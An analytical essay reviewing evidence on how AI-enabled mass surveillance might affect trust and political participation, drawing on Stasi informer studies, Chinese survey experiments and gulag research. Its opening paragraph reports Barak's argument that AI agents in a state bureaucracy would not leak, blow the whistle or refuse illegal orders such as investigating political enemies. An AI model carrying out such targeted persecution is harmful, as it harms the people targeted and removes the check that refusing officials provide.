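In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own opinion, argues that authoritarian governments have always needed a large and loyal bureaucracy. The KGB purged its own ranks several times to get one. AI agents, by contrast, would not leak, blow the whistle or refuse an illegal order. Barak imagines a tax agency with an AI workforce whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. A human auditor who reads the news may work out why certain names keep coming up, but an AI agent that starts fresh with each task might never find out,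 even if it behaves perfectly well. If he is right, AI makes surveillance more dangerous even where it covers no more people than before.

The legal scholar Julie Cohen (2013) argues that a society's capacity to innovate depends on freedom from surveillance. The law professor William Simon, who disagrees with her about surveillance, quotes an earlier article in which she says that people lean towards the bland and the mainstream when someone monitors their every first move and false start. In *Qualified Trust, not Surveillance, is the Basis of a Stable Society*, Helbing (2013) makes a broader prediction, that the whole economy "never thrives" when people feel controlled. He gives no estimate of the loss and says little about how it would happen.

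The programmer Maciej Cegłowski compares the present with East Germany in a passage that Schneier reproduces in *Maciej Cegłowski on Privacy in the Information Age*. He writes that even police states like the GDR could not monitor everyone, but computers now can. He says one in seven citizens was an informer, far above the archive's figure of one in 89. The lower figure strengthens his argument, because it means a much smaller network did the damage.

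A rough calculation shows how big a leap this comparison involves. Suppose that an East German had 100 friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and that informers were scattered among them at random. The chance that at least one of the 100 was an informer is

1 − (1 − informer density)^100.

In a county with the average informer density, 0.38 percent, the chance of being overheard was 32 percent. In a county one SD above average, at 0.52 percent, it was 41 percent. The main Stasi estimates describe the effect of a difference of about nine percentage points. A system that reads every message raises the chance from 32 to 100 percent, an increase more than seven times as large. If harm rises in proportion, AI monitoring of an average county would do more than seven times the damage of a one-SD increase in informer density.

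No county in the data came close to full coverage, so the proportionality is a guess. Fear could level off early. East Germans could not see the true number of informers, and someone who already assumed they were being overheard would have had little left to hide under full coverage. Fear could also jump at the end, when no conversation is safe any longer. Penney and Schneier do not extrapolate in this way. They call East Germany's network archaic and say that AI surveillance has no real historical precursor. The weaknesses of the Stasi studies therefore don't undermine their prediction, but the studies can't do much to support it either.

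### The betrayal view

The calculation treats being overheard by a machine the same as being overheard by a colleague. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu Xu, 2023) argues that people experience the two very differently.

Xu expects digital surveillance to do less harm than informers do, both to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy, meaning citizens' belief that its orders are right and proper. Software collects information without the close contact, betrayal and lies that informing can involve. An informer has to get close to the target, and Xu writes that humans evolved to guard themselves when they sense that others are near, while a server gives off no such signals. Informers also betray people who trust them, often in return for a job, money or a trip abroad, and some lie about an innocent person to settle a private dispute.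 Citizens who know this goes on become suspicious of each other and think less of a government that encourages it.

Xu expects both kinds of surveillance to deter political action, because both help a state find and punish its opponents. The threat of punishment also makes people doubt that others will act. A man may trust his neighbour completely but still stay home from a protest because he thinks she will be too frightened to join.

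In an invented example, 30 of the 100 residents in a dormitory will sign a petition whatever the others do, 40 will sign once it has at least 25 names, and 30 will never sign. The petition gets 70 signatures. If the university announces that it can trace who signs, and ten of the first 30 residents become too afraid to sign, only 20 people sign. The list never reaches 25 names, so the other 40 don't sign either. Frightening ten people has reduced the total by 50 signatures, although nobody trusts anybody less than before.

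Xu calls digital surveillance a "more dangerous tool of authoritarian control" because trust survives it. Informers made people angry, and that anger hurt the regime. Citizens who barely notice digital surveillance have less reason to resist its spread and take less care to protect themselves. Xu tested this argument on Chinese students and in a national survey, and the results broadly fit.

Lichter and colleagues partly agree. They write in the conclusion of their Stasi study that the shift to electronic methods probably makes their finding on interpersonal trust less important, since that finding concerns spying within people's own social circles. But they think trust in institutions could still suffer. They mention anecdotal evidence suggesting that people no longer knew which communication companies to trust after the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of interception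 by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013.

The betrayal view is most convincing for a system without informants, but China's system uses them. When police there visit a woman over a remark, she cannot tell whether an algorithm flagged it or a friend reported it. If she suspects the friend, AI has done the damage that Xu expects only from people, and more people will have such suspicions if software makes visits more common. Xu also describes algorithms as more accurate and objective than informers. Algorithms don't flag people out of spite, but the false alarms in Xinjiang show that a state can treat a faulty classification as an order. If a government used chatbots that posed as ordinary members of a discussion group, people would again have reason to distrust their friends.

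### The context view

In July 2013, a month after Snowden's first disclosures, Chancellor Angela Merkel, who grew up in the GDR, said that the secret services of democracies and of the GDR were "two completely different things" and that comparing the NSA to the Stasi trivialised what the Stasi had done to people, according to The Local's *Merkel* (2013). President Joachim Gauck gave a more specific reason for rejecting the comparison, quoted in The New American's *Angela Merkel Tells Obama*. He said the Stasi and the KGB wrote down the contents of people's conversations and kept them neatly in big filing cabinets, and the NSA had nothing of the kind.

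AI has made Gauck's reason much weaker, because a state that records calls can now transcribe, file and search all of them, though that doesn't show that any democracy does so. Later in 2013, after allegations that the NSA had monitored her mobile phone, Merkel herself reportedly told President Obama that the agency was like the Stasi. Some of the Stasi's victims still warned against equating the two, according to History News Network's *In Germany, legacy of Stasi puts different perspective on NSA spying*.

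Simon, writing in the Boston Review, calls such comparisons guilt by association, because critics condemn a present-day practice for a feature it shares with a cruel regime, real or fictional. He would ask instead whether surveillance identifies wrongdoers well, whether it spreads the burden on innocent people fairly, and whether officials are held accountable. He thinks broad electronic monitoring often does better on all of these than the human methods it replaces. Witnesses misremember, informants have dubious motives, and even confessions are false surprisingly often.

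Simon regards breadth as a safeguard, which is nearly the opposite of what the reach view implies. Most voters never feel the burden when police stop and search mainly young black men, but a system that monitors everyone also burdens people with influence, who will protest if officials abuse it. Recording can also restrain the state, and prisoners who accuse guards of violence often ask for more cameras. Simon also suggests that surveillance may have a "warming effect" on speech, because people who fear blackmail or attack from other citizens may speak more freely if they believe the police can catch the culprits.

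Simon's argument about accountability is weaker now that language models can do the monitoring. He assumed that electronic surveillance follows fully specified algorithms, so a government could publish the rules and everyone could check them for bias. That works for a camera that photographs cars running a red light. But a language model has billions of learned numbers instead of a list of rules, and even if they were published, a citizen couldn't work out from them which remark would get her flagged. Outsiders can still test such a model for bias, but only if the government lets them.

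The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a far more extreme system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use it and could not be deterred, civilisation might not survive. One remedy would be for everyone to wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, and software and other people would watch the officers.

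Bostrom calculates that the tags would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He thinks they would plausibly pay for themselves through ordinary law enforcement alone, since many kinds of crime would almost disappear, and that they might also encourage useful practices that a lack of social trust now prevents. He says he leaves the downsides almost entirely aside, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claims that a world with such technologies would need this capacity to be safe.

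None of this depends on the Stasi estimates, but their limits give the context view some support. The estimates come from a single dictatorship and cannot separate the effect of the informers from the effect of the punishments that followed their reports. If the punishments caused most of the harm, monitoring without them might cause little. Lichter and colleagues also stress that they measured a net effect, after subtracting any benefits, and that it may differ in other political systems. *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance*, a case study of one local authority, provides a little evidence that rules matter. Monitoring strengthened employees' trust when it supported fairness and protected them, and it could weaken trust when they found it excessive or opaque. This finding may not apply to state monitoring, because employees can change jobs more easily than citizens can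 change countries.

The context view is weak where it depends on governments continuing to obey the law. Barak's argument is uncomfortable here because democracies rely partly on officials who refuse unlawful orders or tell the press about them. A government can also collect data lawfully for years and leave it to a successor that cares less about the rules.

### Where the predictions differ

None of these writers makes a prediction about every outcome. Where a prediction is missing, the table gives the one that follows most naturally from the argument and marks it as inferred. The context column assumes that laws and courts work.

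| Outcome | Reach view | Betrayal view | Context view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal trust | Falls more than under the Stasi (inferred) | Falls slightly, much less than with informers | May rise if crime falls |
| Institutional trust | Falls (inferred) | Falls slightly or not at all | Holds up if people find the rules fair and open (inferred) |
| Participation | Falls steeply, and dissent becomes rare | Falls about as much as with informers | Changes little (inferred), or rises if people fear each other less |
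| Innovation | Falls, because people avoid risky ideas | Falls little outside politics (inferred) | Changes little (inferred) |
| Income | Falls | Falls less than under the Stasi, because trust survives (inferred) | May rise through less crime and cheaper policing |

The reach and betrayal views predict similar effects on participation, so evidence that monitoring silences people doesn't favor either one. They disagree about whether knowing that somebody may be listening is enough to destroy trust, or whether the listener has to be a friend. The answer also affects the prediction about income. If the Stasi made people poorer mainly by making them distrustful, and monitoring by software doesn't damage trust, most of that loss should not recur. If the Stasi made them poorer by blocking their education and careers, a state could repeat the loss without informers by using AI to choose whom to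 block.

The reach view also depends on fear continuing to grow as coverage grows. If people are already about as cautious as they will ever be when one acquaintance in a few hundred informs on them, monitoring that reads everything would make them little more cautious.

The context view differs from the other two on whether surveillance does harm when no punishment follows. It would count against this view if people in democracies gave up lawful reading or speech merely because they had learned of a surveillance programme. Its holders must also believe that courts and legislators can keep surveillance separate from punishment once software will carry out orders for either. The secret police files offer little evidence on that question, because all those services depended on people who could refuse orders.

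## What Stasi informers did to trust and civic life

The betrayal view assumes that informers destroyed trust between people. The main evidence comes from Lichter and colleagues, who found that East Germans from heavily watched counties trusted strangers less and participated less in politics long after the Stasi had gone. Their findings on politics have held up better than their finding on trust.

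### The household panel

These results come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households every year since 1984, at first only in West Germany. Lichter and colleagues take the people under 65 who joined when the survey expanded to the GDR in June 1990, and assign each person the informer density of the county where they lived in 1989. They keep that figure fixed until 2010, so someone who moved from Cottbus to Munich in 1991 would still have the figure for Cottbus. They then apply their border-pair and instrumental-variable methods.

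In 2003 and 2008, interviewers asked whether people agreed that, when dealing with strangers, "it is better to be careful before one can trust them". Only the 12 percent who disagreed count as trusting. The measure of reciprocity averages answers to six questions about returning favours and taking revenge, and a high score means a person repays kindness and doesn't retaliate. People count as politically interested unless they said they had no interest at all. Engagement means taking any part in a political party, a public initiative or local government.

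The table shows the 2019 working paper's estimates of how a one standard deviation (SD) increase in informers affected each outcome. The conversions from SDs into points are approximate.

| Outcome | Average | Effect in SDs | Effect in ordinary units | p-value (few districts) | p-value (shuffling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 12% | −0.10 | −3 points | 0.010 | 0.098 |
| Reciprocity | 5.4 out of 7 | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
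| Intention to vote | 79% | −0.11 | −4.5 points | 0.174 | 0.070 |
| Political interest | 86% | −0.26 | −6 points | 0.016 | under 0.001 |
| Political engagement | 38% | −0.18 | −9 points | under 0.001 | 0.002 |

So few East Germans trust strangers that a loss of three percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, reduces the number who do by about a quarter.

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this large if informers had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. All five results pass the standard tests. The first column of p-values comes from a stricter method that accounts for the small number of districts, 14. For the second, Lichter and colleagues shuffled the outcomes at random 2,999 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced an estimate as large as the real one. They name self-employment as the only notable result that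 weakens under these checks, but in their own figures the intention to vote fails both and trust fails the second.

Lichter and colleagues conclude in both versions of their paper, including the one that the *Journal of the European Economic Association* published in 2021, that surveillance reduced institutional as well as interpersonal trust. Their evidence on institutional trust is indirect, because they measured voting, political interest and engagement, not confidence in courts, police or parliament. People may stay home on election day because they distrust politicians or because politicians bore them. Lichter and colleagues even thought beforehand that surveillance could increase voting, since people who had hated it might vote to keep the socialists out.

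### When the effects appear, and in whom

Election records suggest that the surveillance itself, and not only the later opening of the files, did damage. In the 1990 elections, held in March for the last GDR parliament and in December for the first parliament of reunited Germany, turnout was 0.19 SD lower where the district had one SD more informers. Citizens could not read their files until 1992, so the opening of the files cannot explain this gap. In 2009 the gap was 0.11 SD.

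Lichter and colleagues also conclude that the revelations do not explain the other effects they found. This is plausible for political interest and engagement, because both were already lower in the first years after reunification. The conclusion doesn't follow for trust in strangers, which the panel survey first measured in 2003.

The estimated timing of the turnout effect depends on the method. In the 2015 version of the study, before they combined the border pairs with the instrument, Lichter and colleagues reported significantly lower turnout in heavily watched counties from 2002 onwards, not from 1990.

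About a quarter of the respondents later moved to another county. The estimated loss of trust is 0.06 SD among those who moved and 0.09 SD among those who stayed, a difference well within the margin of error. For people who moved within East Germany, the informer density of the new county made no difference. The effect therefore seems to have persisted after people moved, which makes it less likely that conditions in the counties after 1990, such as factory closures, caused the low trust. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who move differ from people who stay.

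Results for the original respondents' children hint at how long the effects last. Among those born in 1974 or later, who were 15 or younger when the Wall fell, political interest is lower by 0.13 SD, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 SD in the older generations. But their political engagement is lower by 0.18 SD, about as much as their parents'. They may have learned at home to stay out of politics.

For trust, the pattern across generations is hard to explain by exposure to the Stasi:

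| Year of birth | Effect on trust in strangers (SD) |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | −0.10 |
| 1945 to 1959 | −0.04 |
| 1960 to 1973 | −0.09 |
| 1974 or later | −0.06 |

People born between 1945 and 1959 spent their whole adult lives in the GDR, yet they show the smallest loss. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be the same in all four groups. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi's legacy may eventually fade. The figures give some support for this in political interest, but little in trust.

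### Why the sign changes

The raw correlation between informers and trust is positive. The next table shows at which step of the design it turns negative, and how the other four outcomes change from step to step.

| Outcome | All counties | Border pairs | Pairs with county controls | Pairs, controls and instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Reciprocity | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.18 |
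| Intention to vote | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Political interest | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Political engagement | +0.05 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Heavily watched counties differed from others in ways that could explain this. They had fewer inhabitants and more farm workers, and in 1933 they had less unemployment and fewer Communist voters. If people in small farming counties trust strangers a little more readily than people in industrial cities, a simple comparison will show more trust where there were more informers, whatever the informers did. Comparing border pairs removes most of that difference, and adding controls removes more. Nearly every step moves the estimates further from zero, as we would expect if the Stasi had put more informers in places where civic life was already healthier.

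Adding controls for 19 background characteristics (the step from the second column to the third) changes the result for trust from −0.04, which could easily be chance, to −0.09, which is highly significant. This is a reason for scepticism, because the controls should change little if neighbouring counties really were alike in those characteristics.

Both readings are possible because the data are more limited than they seem. The trust estimate uses 1,795 answers, but informer density varies only by county, and there are 78 counties in 51 pairs. Researchers therefore have 51 differences between neighbours from which to estimate the effect of informers while also controlling for 19 other characteristics. With so few, a test of whether neighbouring counties are alike cannot detect modest differences. For example, the more heavily watched county in a pair tended to have had more unrest in 1953.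 This gap, 0.18 SD per SD of informer density, is nearly twice the size of the effect on trust but is not statistically significant. Researchers are right to control for such gaps, but their estimate then depends on which controls they choose.

Other choices affect the estimate less. The trust estimate is −0.06 if each county appears only once in the data, −0.07 with a control for distance to the West German border, −0.09 with a control for political arrests, and −0.14 if the informer count also includes people who provided flats and cover addresses. All four estimates are negative, though the largest in size is more than twice the smallest.

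In the last column, using the instrument hardly changes the result for trust but nearly doubles the effect on engagement. This may be because the Stasi's statistics included dormant files, and an instrument corrects for random errors in informer numbers. Another possibility, less favourable to the estimate, is that rumours and blocked careers, which the instrument cannot separate from informers, drove people out of politics more than informers did.

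### Pre-war differences and spatial noise

One general criticism of research on historical legacies could apply to this study. The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann argued in 2020 that researchers should not treat the division of Germany as a natural experiment. East and West already differed before the Second World War, for instance in the size of the working class and in support for the Communists, and many East Germans left before the Wall went up.

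Most of this criticism does not affect the Stasi study, because Lichter and colleagues compare East Germans with other East Germans. It does apply when they use their estimates to explain differences between East and West Germans, as they do for income in a rough calculation at the end of the paper.

Pre-war differences within East Germany could still bias the results. Lichter and colleagues find no such differences in outcomes from the 1920s and 1930s, but their sample is small, and the test is even weaker for trust. Because nobody surveyed trust in 1925, they use the shares of Protestants and Jews in each county, two groups that earlier research found more trusting than Catholics. The average East German county was 91 percent Protestant, so these shares are a poor measure of trust.

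A better test compares neighbours across the many 1952 district borders that cut through prewar provinces, because people on either side shared a long history. Among these pairs, the effect on trust is −0.09 SD, almost the same as in the whole sample. This is decent evidence that old regional cultures don't explain the result.

The mass departures before 1961 are harder to deal with. If independent-minded people fled some counties more than others, and the Stasi later watched those counties more closely, the people who remained could differ for reasons unrelated to informers. Lichter and colleagues do not control for how many people each county lost in those years.

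Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, made the second criticism in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Nearby places tend to be similar in almost everything, so two unrelated maps may match well by chance, and ordinary significance tests greatly underestimate how likely that is. Kelly took 27 published studies of historical legacies and replaced the historical cause with random noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of them, the noise explained the present at least as well as the real history did.

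A border design gives only partial protection. Neighbouring counties share most of any smooth regional pattern, but they are large enough for it to differ somewhat between them, and the instrument has nearly the same value throughout a district. The shuffling test does not answer Kelly's objection either, because shuffling outcomes at random breaks up the geographical pattern that causes the problem. A test that kept the pattern would probably give higher p-values. The results for political interest and engagement could remain significant with somewhat higher p-values, but the result for trust, already at 0.098, could not.

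Somebody could settle this by replacing the informer numbers with artificial noise, as Kelly did. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2020) have deposited their replication files, which should make the test easier.

### Earlier correlations

Jacob and Tyrell (2010), in *The Legacy of Surveillance*, were the first to link informer numbers to civic life. They compared counties across East Germany, not just neighbouring ones. An additional standard deviation of informers (2.7 per thousand inhabitants) was associated with 0.6 percentage points lower voter turnout, 10 percent less involvement in organisations and 50 percent fewer organ donations after death. Their explanation is that East Germans kept close ties with family and friends but never had the chance to practise cooperating freely with anyone else.

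People who learned to be careful under the Stasi may also be careful with an interviewer, and may deny an interest in politics that they do have. Measuring whether people vote or donate a kidney avoids this problem with survey answers because it doesn't rely on what they tell an interviewer.

The study is weak evidence of cause and effect, however, and is open to Kelly's criticism. Jacob and Tyrell illustrate their argument with maps of the 15 districts. Informers were densest in the north and east of the country and sparsest in the south and in East Berlin, where turnout in 2002 was highest. Any other difference between north and south would produce the same match. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few districts, that falls just short of statistical significance even if each district is independent of its neighbours, which it isn't.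 A halving of organ donations is also suspiciously large next to a 0.6-point change in turnout.

According to Lichter and colleagues, a 2015 study of personality by Friehe and co-authors also compared counties as if the Stasi had distributed its informers at random. It found that counties with more informers had lower scores on some measures of personality and social capital. Lichter and colleagues applied their own design to the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Four showed no significant effect, but agreeableness, which partly reflects trust and altruism, was 0.28 SD lower. This supports the result on trust with different questions, though the answers come from the same people and the same border pairs.

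### A second look at the same people

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* by D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), though it set out to argue something else, that surveillance made East Germans conform. They use the same household panel and compare county pairs across the same district borders, with informer figures for 203 of the 209 county offices, but do not use an instrument. They study only heads of household, follow them for longer and include children of the first respondents once those children head their own households.

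One of their results strengthens the case that informer density measures actual informing. In 2018, about 600 panel respondents who had lived in the GDR answered questions about what they remembered of the Stasi. In places that had had one SD more informers, people were more likely to say that somebody had denounced them (by 0.42 SD) and that they had inspected their own file (by 0.62 SD). This difference would be hard to explain if the extra informers had existed only on paper.

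However, D'Acunto and colleagues find no effect on trust in strangers (estimate 0.001, standard error 0.047). They do not state the scale, but if it is in standard deviations, the true effect probably lies between −0.09 and +0.09. Lichter and colleagues' comparable estimate, which uses border pairs and controls but no instrument, is −0.09, at the edge of that range. Their estimate without controls is −0.04, well inside it. D'Acunto and colleagues also find no effect on household income, whereas Lichter and colleagues find that people from heavily watched counties earned less.

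D'Acunto and colleagues wanted to show that conformity, rather than distrust, explains why people from heavily watched counties are cautious with money, so finding no effect on trust suited their argument. The choice of household heads, the added children and the different controls may each account for part of the gap between studies, and nobody has published a comparison that changes one of them at a time. But a robust effect on trust should survive such changes.

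The two teams also disagree about political extremism. Lichter and colleagues find slightly more people at the far ends of the political scale in heavily watched counties, though the result is only marginally significant. D'Acunto and colleagues find fewer, by 3.7 percentage points from an average of 14 percent. The teams draw the line between moderate and extreme in different places, which may fully explain the disagreement.

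Findings differ on whether Stasi surveillance made people more or less likely to move away. In 2015, Lichter and colleagues found that heavily watched counties lost more people after 1989, but in 2019 they found no significant effect on whether people moved away. D'Acunto and colleagues find that heavily watched counties lost fewer people.

Chance can produce large estimates in samples like these, as some of D'Acunto and colleagues' own results show. They report that one standard deviation more informers, about one or two per thousand people, makes people ten percentage points more likely to describe themselves as heterosexual in 2016. Only 15 percent of the sample described themselves otherwise, so taken literally, the additional informers shrank that group by two thirds. Fear of telling an interviewer that they were not heterosexual might explain part of this, but the estimate rests on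 621 people, and the true effect is probably much smaller. D'Acunto and colleagues also tested two outcomes that surveillance should not change, religious belief and worry about financial markets, and neither changed.

The two teams' findings on participation are closer. D'Acunto and colleagues do not study voting or party work, but they find that people from heavily watched counties go to church less (by 0.16 standard deviations), although they are no less religious. Churches were among the few places in the GDR where people could meet outside the party's control, and the regime disapproved of attendance. Avoiding church decades later therefore closely resembles withdrawing from politics.

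The evidence that Stasi informers caused people to withdraw from public life is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced general trust. A loss of general trust is likely but unproven, and if it happened, it was probably no larger than 0.1 SD for each one-SD increase in informers. On the betrayal view, software would avoid the damage informers did to trust, so the smaller that damage was, the less difference replacing informers with software would make to trust.

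Historians disagree about the damage too. Stefan Wolle describes East German society as deeply torn, while Jens Gieseke argues that the Stasi was barely able to intrude on family life. The statistics don't show who is right, because the panel's question was about trust in strangers. Informers betrayed friends, neighbours and colleagues, and neither team estimates how trust in these groups changed.

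## Whether trust is lost by being watched or by being betrayed

The betrayal view depends on distinguishing two ways surveillance can reduce trust. With betrayal, people doubt their acquaintances because any of them might be an informer. With observation, people learn only that the state is watching, which gives them reason to doubt the police, and perhaps the company whose server the police read, but not their friends.

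Lichter and colleagues designed their Stasi study with this distinction in mind. They expected autocratic repression in general to reduce trust in institutions, and they looked at trust between people because the Stasi recruited informers from its targets' social circles. For the same reason, they think their finding on interpersonal trust is less relevant to electronic surveillance, though such surveillance may still reduce trust in institutions. But their data can't separate the two mechanisms, because the Stasi used informers and telephone taps together.

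Being watched could also weaken trust between people indirectly. Friends learn to rely on each other partly by sharing secrets and finding that nothing bad happens. If people stop sharing secrets because a machine might be listening, they lose those chances to build trust, even though nobody has betrayed anybody.

### An experiment with two kinds of surveillance

Xu compared the two mechanisms directly in March 2019. Survey staff approached students in dining halls and on campus roads at two universities, one in northern and one in western China, and offered them five yuan (about 75 US cents) to fill in a questionnaire. About half agreed, 539 in total. The questionnaire was on paper because people who had just read about online surveillance might have censored themselves in an online survey.

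All the students read the same story. Their university orders everyone in a new residence hall to move to one of its oldest and worst-kept dormitories, without lowering the rent. The residents consider complaining to the Ministry of Education through an online mailbox. They are more likely to succeed if more of them complain, but if the university finds out who took part, it may interrogate them or record a demerit against them.

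The story had three endings. In one, the university promised benefits to some students in the hall, who agreed to secretly find out who was complaining and report their names. In another, the university could identify the complainers by monitoring online activity through its servers. In the third, the complaints were anonymous.

The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading the ending. The table shows how much more their answers changed than the answers of students who read that complaints were anonymous. The p-values come from randomly reassigning the endings 1,000 times.

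| Outcome | Average | Effect of informers | Effect of server monitoring | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in students in the same hall (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 (p < 0.001) | −0.6 (p < 0.001) | 0.004 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 (p < 0.001) | −0.3 (p = 0.12) | 0.001 |
| Own willingness to complain (1–4) | 2.3 | −0.12 (p = 0.28) | −0.28 (p = 0.002) | 0.15 |
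| Share of students expected to complain | 44% | −18 points (p < 0.001) | −16 points (p < 0.001) | 0.55 |
| Willingness to criticise online (1–4) | 2.5 | −0.14 (p = 0.24) | −0.16 (p = 0.09) | 0.91 |
| Willingness to criticise in front of other students (1–4) | 3.2 | −0.18 (p = 0.24) | +0.04 (p = 0.71) | 0.14 |

Informers reduced trust by about 0.65 SD and server monitoring by about 0.3 SD. Informers also greatly reduced students' approval of the university, while monitoring had little or no effect on it. Both made students expect far fewer others to complain. Xu estimates that these lower expectations, rather than the loss of trust, explain why surveillance made students less willing to complain themselves. That estimate assumes that no unmeasured trait, such as general timidity, affected both students' expectations of others and their own willingness to complain.

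Xu concludes that both kinds of surveillance deter participation. The evidence is stronger for server monitoring, because the effect of informers on willingness to complain could easily be chance. Xu suggests that students thought they could hide an online complaint from the people in their hall. The informers' effect is statistically significant in an alternative model, but that model calculates its margins of error from only two groups, the two universities, which is too few to be reliable.

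### What the experiment can't separate

The trust question was about students in the same residence hall, and in the story just before it, some of those students were spying for the university. Trusting them less was the obvious response. This is the betrayal mechanism, but it doesn't show that informers make people distrust anyone else. The Stasi result is about trust in strangers, and the experiment has no comparable question after the story.

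The effect of server monitoring is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. The regression results imply that trust fell by only about a quarter of a point among students who read about monitoring. It rose by about a third of a point among those who read that complaints were anonymous, so more than half of the measured effect comes from the comparison group. Perhaps students in both groups already assumed that their university was watching. The promise of anonymity would then have been a relief, and reading about server monitoring would have changed little about what students believed. Among students who read about informers, trust fell by about one point.

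Answering twice may have exaggerated the effects too. Another 186 students answered the questions only after reading the ending. On most outcomes their answers were similar to those of students who answered twice, but on trust they differed in both surveillance groups. Xu suggests that repeating a question makes people think harder about how far they trust others. Students who answered twice may also have guessed what the researcher was looking for. Either explanation casts more doubt on the size of each effect than on the difference between them, because students in both groups answered twice.

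The experiment supports the part of Xu's theory about disloyalty much better than the part about people relaxing when they don't sense a human nearby. It can't test the second part because the students only read a paragraph on paper, and the paragraph about informers had no more sights or sounds in it than the one about servers. The informer paragraph described dorm-mates who secretly reported on their friends for a reward, so the results suggest that disloyalty matters, but they can't show how much of the damage came from the secrecy and how much from the reward.

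Surveillance by people doesn't have to involve betrayal. China's local surveillance agents use their knowledge of a community's worries to reassure discontented residents and warn resistant ones, according to Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*. A resident who knows that an agent works for the authorities can be careful around that agent without suspecting everyone else in the building. An experiment using a story about an agent who works openly would show whether people object to human watchers in general or only to secret ones.

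### The Tianjin explosions

Xu tested the theory outside a campus using the explosions that killed 173 people at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin late on 12 August 2015. As the news spread, surveillance and censorship on the social network Weibo rose to about ten times their level earlier in the month. Interviewers for the Chinese General Social Survey were working across the country at the time, so Xu could compare internet users interviewed shortly before the explosions with those interviewed shortly after, a design called an interrupted time series. The comparison allowed for differences between provinces.

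In the two weeks after the explosions, agreement that the law protects public criticism of the government fell by 0.72 points on a five-point scale, and agreement that petitions go unobstructed fell by 0.75 points. Agreement that most people can be trusted fell by only 0.13 points, which is not statistically significant.

Xu takes this as support for the view that digital surveillance does not damage trust between people, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 0.41 points to a rise of 0.14. A fall of 0.41 points would be about 0.45 SD, a larger drop than server monitoring caused in the experiment. The estimate also changes with the time window. Comparing one week on either side gives a fall of 0.52 points (not significant), and comparing three weeks gives a significant rise of 0.20.

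It's also unclear whether people were reacting to surveillance, to the posts they could see disappearing, or to a recent disaster that many blamed on corrupt officials. To try to isolate the effect of surveillance, Xu compares provinces by how many of their counties had joined a police camera programme. Confidence in petitions fell more in provinces with more such counties, as the theory predicts. For free speech, the same pattern is too weak to distinguish from chance. The disaster could also have hidden a loss of trust caused by surveillance if it brought people closer together.

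The evidence on institutional trust is no clearer. Support for the government fell by 0.72 points, and Xu attributes this to the accident, partly because the fall was smaller in provinces with more surveillance capacity. But the survey measured support by asking whether well-meant government reforms that break the law deserve recognition, and a loyal citizen who respects the law might say no. It is therefore still unclear whether electronic surveillance can harm trust in institutions, as Lichter and colleagues expect, although the students' approval of their university barely changed.

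Reactions may also change as people learn more about the surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, propose that people's response depends on whether they know that the state intends to control them, as well as on how intrusive the surveillance is. The students in the experiment knew exactly what the university wanted, and most seem to have forgiven it for monitoring its servers. In a separate study, Chen and Zhan argue that digital monitoring makes people comply in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. A short questionnaire or a two-week comparison measures only the first reaction.

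### Neighbours of Stalin's camps

If informers damage trust mainly by betraying people close to them, the damage should be greatest among people who know each other. The Stasi studies lack data on this, but *Stalin and the origins of mistrust* (Nikolova, Popova and Otrachshenko, 2022) has it for the former Soviet Union. The study mapped 474 camps of the gulag, the forced-labour system that about 20 million people passed through before Stalin's death in 1953. It compared 2016 survey answers from 16,415 people in ten former Soviet republics and Mongolia, according to how far each person lived from a former camp.

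People within 10 kilometres of a camp trusted others slightly less, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. Among them, 16.7 percent reported complete distrust, compared with 14.2 percent of people further away. In a simple linear model this overall difference is only marginally significant, but the results for particular groups and institutions are more informative:

| Trust in | Difference near a camp (points out of 5) | Statistically significant? |
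|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | −0.17 | Yes |
| Family | −0.01 | No |
| People met for the first time | −0.05 | No |
| Foreigners | +0.07 | No |
| Police | −0.26 | Yes |
| Courts | −0.27 | Yes |
| Local government | −0.20 | Yes |

People near the camps also thought it less likely that someone in their neighbourhood would return a lost wallet. They trusted banks, charities, trade unions and religious organisations no less than people elsewhere did. These institutions had no part in the repression or did not exist under Stalin.

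Nikolova and colleagues link distrust of neighbours to informing. A Communist Party report from 1935 recorded 27,650 resident police agents and 270,777 informants. Many families lived in communal flats with thin walls. One woman remembered her father showing the children how to listen to the neighbours through a glass held against the wall. After that, the children were afraid of the neighbours too.

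The study doesn't isolate the effect of informing, though, because it measures how far people live from a camp, and Soviet citizens informed on each other everywhere. Nikolova and colleagues argue that people near a camp could see more clearly what happened to those who were denounced. If so, the study measures the effect of visible punishment in a society that already had informers.

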